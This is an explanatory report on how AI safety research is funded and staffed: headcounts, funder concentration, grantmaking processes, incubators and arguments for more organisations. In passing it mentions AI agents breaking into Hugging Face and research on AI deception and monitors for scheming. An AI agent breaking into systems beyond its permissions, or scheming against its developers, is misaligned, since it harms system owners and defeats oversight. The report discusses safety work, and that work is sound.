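# Funding new independent AI safety organisations: effects on where researchers work and on the unity of the field

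## Who pays for and employs AI safety researchers

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially harm that might result if people misuse very capable systems or lose control of them. Technical researchers study how to train models to do what their developers intend (alignment), understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and get useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts (AI control). Others work on law, standards, international agreements and advocacy, which are usually called AI governance.

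Perhaps 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, at more than a hundred organisations, and one philanthropic funder supplied most of the field's grant money. Some grantmakers pay people to found new organisations, and hope that some of the founders will come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Other funders and researchers would rather recruit more donors, build fewer and larger organisations, or encourage talented people to join the labs.

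### Kinds of employer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams, whose members can work directly on their employer's unreleased models. Some other developers do much less safety work. In the spring of 2026, an independent contractor spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers. The contractor concluded in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI had essentially no safety teams. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded and which has raised $3 billion, had an estimated 50 employees and had published only a short manifesto and a link for job applicants.

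Independent organisations are those that no frontier lab owns or controls. Many are nonprofits. Redwood Research, for example, developed much of the early work on AI control, and its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Others are companies with investors, such as the interpretability firm Goodfire. An organisation can also switch between these forms. Ought, an alignment research nonprofit, spun off a company called Elicit in September 2023, sold it the intellectual property and moved most of its own staff there.

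Organisations that are independent of the labs may still depend on a funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) includes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Some organisations have several funders. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

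Universities employ safety researchers too, mostly in groups of five to twenty around one or a few professors. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one of the older groups. Governments are the newest kind of employer. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States and the European Union have since set up their own bodies. Other organisations, such as MATS, mainly train researchers or give them office space.

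### How many people and organisations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-time staff. His estimate for 2022 was 400.

The technical list has 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, of whom 620 worked at organisations still active in 2025. The average is about nine FTEs per organisation, but 39 of the 70 have five or fewer. At the larger end, McAleese estimated 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute and 40 at Anthropic. Independent nonprofits and companies employ more than half of the technical FTEs, university groups around a fifth, and the frontier labs about one in seven. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and about 500 FTEs.

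McAleese fitted exponential curves to data from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, so both doubled roughly every three to four years. If these rates are exact, the average organisation is shrinking by 2% or 3% a year. That would matter to anyone worried about fragmentation, the division of the field into many small organisations that find it hard to share staff and plans.

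The data cannot really support that inference, though. McAleese's published table gives one headcount for each organisation, with no history. The staff curve therefore appears to depend on when organisations opened and closed, and to miss hiring by existing organisations. Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff would be counted from 2010, when the company was founded, although it surely hired most of them later. So the growth rates are better evidence of how often people start organisations than of how large those organisations become.

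It is also somewhat uncertain whether growth is slowing. One reader thought the 2025 points looked like the start of a levelling-off. McAleese replied that he had compiled the data in September, so organisations founded later that year were missing. His previous model had underestimated the field's size, predicting 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the number he later counted.

Readers raised other problems with the totals. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff himself. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia argued that he had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed many academics who do the same work under another name. The commenter also pointed to Chinese research institutes as a likely gap. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for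 the Future of Intelligence suggested that the list might also overcount, since it credited the centre with 25 FTEs when perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he had guessed such fractions and might have guessed too high.

The list also counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Deleting one entry leaves 69 technical organisations and either 635 or 605 FTEs. This correction is small compared with the omission of academics, which the academic commenter expected to outweigh any overcounting. So 1,100 is a fair rough figure for the staff of self-described safety organisations, but probably too low for everyone who does safety research.

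MATS Research's 2026 census should eventually give a better figure. Its contractor tried to identify every organisation working on AI safety, including those doing policy work or training newcomers, and to find or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. Almost all the information came from public sources. The contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in 2026, but no published version could be found by early December.

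The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* explain why counting the people who work in AI safety is hard, even with weeks of paid time. Some people held senior roles at four or more organisations, because funders often become advisers to the groups they fund, so adding up staff pages counts them several times. Contractors may not be listed at all. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, but many of the projects it supports have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk. Anyone doing the count has to decide what fraction of each such organisation to include.

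### The funders

Frontier labs pay their own safety staff, and governments pay for their institutes. Most independent organisations rely on philanthropy. The best current list of philanthropic funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a platform where donors fund projects in public. It also does regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to award on their own judgement. The figures below are from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 update, and the shares are calculated from them. A dash means the bulletin has no figure.

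| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
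| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $11M | under 1% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | — | $10M | under 1% |
| Manifund | $6M | 1% | $8M | under 1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | under 1% | $4M | under 1% |
| **Total** | **$566M** | | **$1,852M** | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so much of the money it directs belongs to other people. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed only Jaan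 Tallinn's money until 2026, when Moskovitz became a second donor.

These funders operate on very different scales. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by November 2026. Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also employs about 75 of the 140 full-time-equivalent grantmaking staff counted in the bulletin. That is a little over half, which is close to its share of the money.

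**Measuring the concentration.** The largest funder's share is a useful number, but it leaves out how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often use the sum of squared shares, also known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Write each funder's share as a fraction of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H would be 1 with a single funder and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 with three equal funders. 1/H is therefore the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, which is easier to picture than H itself.

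For 2025, Coefficient Giving's share adds 0.72² ≈ 0.52 to the sum of squared shares, Longview's adds about 0.01, and all the others together add a little under 0.01. The sum is 0.54, so grant money was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders. For 2026 the sum falls to 0.33, or 3.0 equal funders. Coefficient Giving's spending more than doubles over the same period, but its share falls because the other funders' combined total rises faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

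Employment is far more dispersed than funding. The same sum on McAleese's technical headcounts gives about 0.03, equivalent to about 33 employers of equal size. This result depends considerably on guesses about headcounts at the labs. Tripling the figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would cut 33 to about 19, but no plausible correction brings it near the figure for funders. An independent researcher has many possible employers, though many of them apply to the same funder.

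Several of the 2026 entries are targets or guesses, and the results depend on them. In its first version, published in the summer, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's giving at about $350 million by doubling the funder's apparent half-year total. The November table uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. With the summer figures, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 56% and the index is 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 funders of equal size.

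The OpenAI Foundation affects the 2026 figures even more. In June it announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber risks, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62%, and the index would correspond to 2.4 equal funders. Much of the apparent diversification of funding in 2026 therefore depends on one new funder with close ties to a frontier lab.

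Coefficient Giving's entry is also uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, but Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would make its share 69%. For 2026 it expects to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August. Commitments also differ from spending, because a three-year grant counts in full in the year it is awarded.

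Double counting is harder to remove. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and some of that money may appear again as BlueDot's grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund acknowledges such repeats and expects them to make little difference overall, which seems right because most of the affected rows are for small amounts.

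Funders are not the same as donors, since one donor can give through several funders and one funder can distribute money from several donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Tallinn's $34 million, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors share a panel of evaluators. Counting these sums under Coefficient Giving raises the index for 2026 from 0.33 to 0.35. But not all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from other donors that year across all its causes, from global health to AI. It is unclear how much of this went to AI safety, so we can't calculate a proper index of donors.

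The table leaves out many small funders. Manifund introduced a larger database of grants in *Announcing Trace*, and by November the database covered more than 800 funders and $3.5 billion, partly through rough estimates. Adding small funders would lower the index only slightly, because the index squares each funder's share and the square of a small share is tiny. Including what the labs spend on their own safety teams would change the index much more, but outside applicants can't apply for that money.

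### How funding became so concentrated

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. It took up AI safety when few large donors were interested, and the other early funders were much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, made many small grants totalling only about $5 million to $6 million a year. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a serious rival, the Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, though not only to AI safety, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022). After FTX collapsed in November, Beckstead (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* that the staff had quit and would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised.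 The collapse also affected other funders, since the Future Fund had given $15 million to Longview (Fortune, 2022).

No donor of that size took FTX's place in the next three years. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the plan seemed not to have materialised. In 2023 the labs helped set up a fund for outside research, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts at just over $10 million. It now appears to be winding down. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank to $1.2 million of recorded grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026, and the much smaller Transformative AI Fund succeeded it. Coefficient Giving, however, doubled its commitments in 2025, from $168 million. The bulletin's compiler remarked in the summer that, despite AI's new prominence, the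 big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time.

The funding of AI safety research may be about to change. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. The projection covers all charitable causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

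New donors of this kind would lower the index, but their money would come from the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also hold much of their wealth in AI. If he is right, a crash in AI valuations could cut the budgets of several nominally separate funders at once.

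## How a grant becomes a new organisation

New AI safety organisations often begin with one or two people, a plan and enough money for their first year. Some founders apply for that money, while others hear from a grantmaker who has a project in mind and wants someone to run it. Incubators help both kinds of founder find colleagues, advice and more funding.

### Open applications and regranting

The most familiar route is to answer a funder's call for proposals. For example, Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects accepted expressions of interest from individuals and organisations anywhere in the world until 25 January 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals*. A grantmaker investigates promising applications and often asks for changes to the plan before recommending a grant.

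Slow funding decisions are hard on a project with no reserves. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), which announced a fund intended to answer applicants faster, described a game of "donor-chicken" in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. Every application could mean weeks or months of uncertainty, so a founder might have to wait that long to continue a small trial that had gone well.

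Regranting avoids much of this delay, because a regrantor who already knows the founder can decide alone. Manifund can make a grant within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants totalling $6 million, an average of about $26,000. Coefficient Giving publicly listed 226 grants for that year, with an average of $1.8 million. A typical Manifund grant can therefore pay one person to test an idea for a few months, but the founder has to look elsewhere for the money to hire a team.

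### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an unusual method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), to turn several evaluators' opinions into grants. It recruits these evaluators, or "recommenders", for one round at a time.

Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, given how much money the organisation already has. They do this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. The resulting curve, vᵢⱼ(x), is the value that recommender i puts on another dollar for organisation j when it already has x dollars. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, wᵢ(y), which is the value of letting recommender i direct another dollar after they have directed y dollars.

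In simplified form, the software then spends the budget in small steps:

1. Find the recommender whose wᵢ is currently highest.
2. Give the next sum to the organisation with the highest vᵢⱼ for that recommender, counting what the other recommenders have already given it.
3. Move both curves along and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose a funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and has $200,000 to give in two grants of $100,000. Ana rates a first grant to organisation X at 10 and a first grant to organisation Y at 0. Ben's ratings are the reverse. Both rate organisation Z at 6 for a first grant and 6 for a second. If the funder averaged the ratings, X and Y would each score 5, and Z would get all $200,000. Under the S-process, Ana funds X, Ben funds Y, and Z gets nothing. If Ana had another $100,000 to give, she would compare Z with a second grant to X, and she would fund Z if she rated that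 second grant at only 4.

An organisation can thus do very well with one strong supporter and several indifferent evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders, six in a main group and three each in groups focused on freedom and fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1.6 million, for example, with 97% of it coming from the three people in the freedom group. To balance this, the fund added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves. The simulated recommender directed about 10% of the round's $34.3 million, including nearly three quarters of FAR.AI's $919,000.

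The funder's own curves matter just as much. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness groups to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom group directed $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million. Tallinn, the round's only funder, could also adjust the final amounts himself. Many people therefore share the work of evaluation, but one donor keeps a great deal of control.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for many new projects. The fund therefore asks a separate set of trusted people to approve "speculation grants", most of which reach the recipient within a month of approval. Those on the 2025 list range from $10,000 to $520,000. An application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the full round, which is why more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received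 one.

About 28% of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only if it finds other donors. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost in the algorithm. Matching encourages a wider range of funders, but the condition is harder to meet for a founder with no previous donors than for an established organisation.

Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a faster version, with a round every three months. Anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year can join, and donors keep control of their money. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the amount they recommend. Habryka also intends to drop the requirement for a speculation grant.

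### Active grantmaking

All these routes depend on somebody proposing the project. Coefficient Giving has concluded that, for most of the work it wants to see, nobody suitable will propose a project. In active grantmaking, its staff first decide what work is missing and outline an organisation that could do it. They then look for a founder, persuade that person to take the money, and adapt the project to the founder's strengths and views.

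Coefficient Giving had done this several times before late 2025, when it began hiring recruiters to search for founders full time. It offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The gaps it has wanted to fill include:

- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that have few AI safety organisations;
- better model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants a model to behave;
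- security software that could detect and block an attempt to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- tools to find dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory, and a better system for reporting incidents;
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty;
- ways for companies or countries to defuse a crisis;
- a credible scorecard of AI companies, and more outside auditors.

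Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and asks for people to build the equivalent institutions for AI. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to hear from staff at frontier labs. This is still active grantmaking, because the funder goes looking for founders, but they can bring their own plans.

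The approach can be quick once the funder has found a suitable founder. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman, who has a Fields Medal, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But the 12-day approval is weak evidence of how long it usually takes to get from idea to organisation, because it excludes the search for a founder, and few founders have Tsimerman's reputation.

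### The dispute over grantmaking capacity

Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing an old grant or answering an application. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising for more grantmakers, and estimated that a new one would direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. It argued that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, and was extending its hiring deadline because too few people had applied.

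One reader, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports AI journalism. He pointed out that the fund hires people temporarily, and that within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to organisations like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and said that if it doesn't work, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

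Coefficient Giving gave four reasons why an organisation it likes may still be short of money:

1. The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer.
2. It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
3. It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months.
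4. It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion, and no one has had time.

Only the third and fourth reasons are about a shortage of staff, so hiring more grantmakers would do little about the first two. Coefficient Giving added that most of the new staff time on the team concerned would go to strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications. Coefficient Giving also sometimes knew things about the fund's grantees that made it doubt the grants. Another reader sensibly suggested passing such information to the fund.

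The fund's 2025 grants support the sceptic less than they first appear to. It recommended $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. Apollo isn't on the list. The total is $2.75 million, well short of $10 million for each organisation. Part-time evaluators can evidently choose sensible recipients among well-known organisations, but that doesn't mean they could responsibly make grants ten times as large or find someone to start a new organisation.

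Coefficient Giving's estimate of $30 million per new recruit is also questionable. In the summer of 2026, Manifund put Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at 70 full-time equivalents. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, that is about $14 million each, less than half the estimate. Some of the 70 presumably do supporting work, and a recruit who handled large renewals could easily exceed $30 million. But the recruits were supposed to spend much of their time on active grantmaking, which moves money more slowly. The estimate and the case for active grantmaking are each plausible, but one person is unlikely to commit $30 million while doing that much active grantmaking.

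Coefficient Giving's procedures also limited how many grants it could make. In 2026 it shortened its investigations and removed approval steps, and it says that each grantmaker can now handle more grants, but staff time was still its main constraint. The best reading of the dispute is that a shortage of grantmakers holds back new organisations more than it holds back good existing ones, some of which could get more money if Coefficient Giving lowered its funding standards.

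It's less clear why the posts are hard to fill. The sceptic had heard that candidates needed about six years' experience. Coefficient Giving disagreed, and named four people who had joined one team during or soon after their studies and soon directed large sums. Another reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving also said that it could take on only a limited number of junior people without more managers. So it may be that Coefficient Giving would hire few of the many people who want to be grantmakers.

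### Incubators

Incubators try to increase the number of founders. Several earlier attempts produced little. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project published a post-mortem after about a year, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which has started many charities in other fields, has repeatedly turned down money to work on AI.

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit that helps founders choose a project, find a co-founder and meet donors. Its pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 attracted more than 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations, according to its *Catalyze is hiring* (2025). Participants reported that the programme had either made their organisation possible or saved them an average of 11 months. These are the founders' own estimates, and gratitude may have biased them. Some had also started work before the programme. TamperSec, which builds tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware, had been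 working full time since September 2024 and had three other backers.

The 11 organisations wanted very different amounts. According to Catalyze Impact, Anchor Research, which tests how AI systems behave over days or weeks, asked for $50,000 to $200,000, while TamperSec wanted up to $1.5 million for its product and another $500,000 for work on transparency. Several had not yet decided whether to be nonprofits or companies. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* estimates that launching a nonprofit takes about $50,000 to $300,000. The network shows its donors three to six proposals per round.

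Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, takes only companies. It invests up to $500,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Its first group, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. The second group had six teams at Seldon Lab's demo day in April 2026.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety centre, asked what the first group would have achieved without Seldon. Co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon Labs, the parent company, was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment. That is less than 6% of the $10 million. Kran also credited the programme with Workshop Labs' successful funding round, and said the company had confirmed this. He said the programme had also helped keep out an investor who might have ruined one company's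 mission. Seldon probably had some influence, but the $10 million is a poor measure of it.

Halcyon Futures makes grants, invests in companies and incubates both companies and nonprofits. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* (2026) that it helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. This is by far the largest published total for an AI safety incubator, but it includes work on biological and cyber risks, and a few very large investments could easily be raising the average of $15 million per organisation.

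Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley with more than 25 resident organisations, now looks for founders who already know what they want to build. Its earlier programme, the Constellation Incubator, lasted four months and accepted people without a settled idea. Its new Founders Residency lasts six months and will take three to six teams in January 2027. The residency provides no money and takes no equity. Constellation expects most teams to have funding already, and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

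Adding up all these programmes' results would be a mistake, because several of them can count the same organisation. Luthien, which develops AI control software, took part in Catalyze's pilot, received a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and later pitched at Seldon's demonstration day. Each backer can fairly count Luthien as one of its successes.

### What a founder needs besides money

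Many funders can't easily pay a person who has no charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a host that has it, and requires independent researchers to have a host. A fiscal sponsor can act as this host. It receives the grant, pays salaries and bills, and takes legal responsibility for the project, so the founder can start work before setting up a charity. The sponsor's board oversees the project until the project has its own board.

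A few sponsors support a large number of projects. Ashgro was due to receive all or part of eight grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, including Catalyze Impact's. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a guide to services for founders, also names the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Rethink Priorities as sponsors, and Impact Ops for help with administration. AISafety.com put together a *Founder Toolkit* after Ryan Kidd of MATS had repeatedly sent founders the same list.

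Founders get more from a shared office than a place to work. Constellation argues that founders in Berkeley find staff and funders more easily, and pick up unwritten knowledge from their neighbours. It thinks that good people nearby and honest criticism are scarcer than money at this stage. Constellation has an interest in this argument because it offers people and advice, but the popularity of shared offices in Berkeley and London suggests that founders value them.

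The first hires may be the hardest part. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, argued in 2026 that AI safety lacks generalists more than researchers. By generalists they meant people who can manage operations, hiring or a new programme. More than 20 research fellowships had opened, and the two organisations expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They based their argument partly on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and made it when announcing a residency for generalists. Halcyon has a similar concern. It wants fellows to go through thousands of contacts and match them with the organisations it supports, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

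Renewal of the first grant is far from automatic, even after a good year. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the recommenders change each round, and an earlier grant doesn't guarantee another. Coefficient Giving particularly focuses on expanding its best grantees, but a renewal may have to wait until someone has time to investigate it. A founder with a one-year grant may therefore need to start fundraising again within months of starting the organisation.

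### What happened to earlier organisations

Apollo Research has grown in the way that funders hope new organisations will. Marius Hobbhahn and his colleagues started it in 2023, with the charity Rethink Priorities as fiscal sponsor, to study whether AI systems deceive their developers. It has since tested models for several frontier labs. The Frontier Model Forum also announced it as one of 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total from the AI Safety Fund, which the labs helped to create. Apollo's grant was for monitors that detect scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal that developers didn't intend.

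The nonprofit Ought instead spun off a company, Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Elicit raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* compared this with OpenAI's conversion and raised the question of how donors felt about paying for research that became a private business. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund and a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that donors had probably done well. He estimated from tax filings that Ought had spent about $10 million as a nonprofit and recovered $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit. Ought has an independent board and can spend the money on its charitable mission. It recently gave perhaps $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure.

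About 80% of the money came back to the charity, which is remarkable for a research grant. It is harder to judge whether AI safety gained. Donors had paid for alignment research, and most of the people they supported now work on a commercial product. Chen thinks the product helps people reason better, which was Ought's mission from the beginning, but a donor who mainly wanted alignment research might reasonably be disappointed.

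Many other projects leave little trace. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS kept finding websites with a statement about the importance of AI risk, a contact address and no sign of later work. McAleese's technical list includes few staff at closed organisations, but he compiled it in 2025 and would have missed many organisations that had already disappeared. Nobody has published a reliable failure rate, so it is hard to judge a new founder's chances from a list of successful grantees.

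OpenAI is the most awkward case. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted some influence over how OpenAI approached safety, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to attract investors, and OpenAI is now one of the largest frontier labs.

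During the 2026 dispute over grantmakers, one reader called the OpenAI grant fairly terrible in hindsight and said that Coefficient Giving should publicly examine what went wrong. It's hard to say how much difference the money made. OpenAI already had wealthy backers and would probably have survived without it, and the board seat may have done some good. But the grant came with more influence than most funders get, and OpenAI still didn't remain a nonprofit research organisation. A small seed grant gives a funder much less influence over what the recipient becomes.

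## The case for starting more organisations

A funder of new organisations has to expect some of them to close or turn into something else. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that the risk was well worth taking, though he warned readers that he was biased because he had recently started Apollo Research. Two years later, Ryan Kidd of MATS made the related argument that the AI safety field discourages potential founders.

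### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations and training programmes turn away many people who could do useful safety work.
2. Existing organisations can't grow fast enough to employ these people.
3. A failed organisation costs little, because most of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work.
4. The field therefore needs more organisations.

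He agreed that a talented person should normally join an existing organisation and learn from its senior staff. He thought AI safety was an exception because so many capable people had no organisation to join. Apollo was new and had little track record, but its first applicants alone could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations. He had also seen frontier labs, Redwood and MATS reject people he would have accepted. Some of them could do independent research on a grant, but people with families or established careers rarely want such insecure work, and most people prefer to work in a team.

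Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covers those who could contribute within a month of starting a job, while the higher one includes people who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

Hobbhahn based the estimate on impressions from Apollo's hiring, other organisations' rejections and conversations with people who were recruiting. He said he had no solid method, and he kept the underlying numbers private. The estimate may count some people more than once, since the same person could be rejected by Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic. On the other hand, many engineers at technology companies might have joined a safety organisation but had never applied to one. One reader asked why safety jobs paid so well if talent was so plentiful. Employers were presumably still competing for some kinds of people, most likely experienced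 ones.

To show how fast the field needed to grow, Hobbhahn compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. Only 100 to 500 people worked on alignment at the time, so matching those projects would take roughly a thousandfold increase. If AI powerful enough to transform the world arrived around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could grow tenfold in about four years, but probably not in two.

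The comparison is loose, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories. Still, Hobbhahn was very ambitious, since tenfold growth in two years means more than tripling every year. McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years.

Hobbhahn thought new organisations would be worth funding even if more than half failed, because their staff could take their new skills elsewhere and some might otherwise have joined teams that make AI more capable. He had heard the worry that new organisations would keep people who could do more at a frontier lab, but replied that the labs had more money, status and computing power and could probably hire anyone they really wanted.

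This argument is more convincing for junior staff than for founders. Someone who can lead a research team usually has other good options, so if their organisation fails, the field may lose a year or more of their work.

Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" for small groups. Up to five people would get $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, to cover salaries, computing, food and an office. He also suggested a six-month version, with $250,000 to $500,000 for five people. Even a fairly junior group would qualify if it had a reasonable plan. A successful group could become an organisation, and the others could disband without ill feeling.

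### Open Philanthropy's reply

Ajeya Cotra, the programme officer who handled Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, replied in the comments on Hobbhahn's post that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and might support some new organisations. But she warned that someone who started one after reading the post wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money.

Part of the problem was a shortage of staff. Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and she had no team. She had begun making grants in November 2022, spent the first few months on applicants affected by FTX's collapse, and then spent much of her time on existing grantees. She had not opened a general call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

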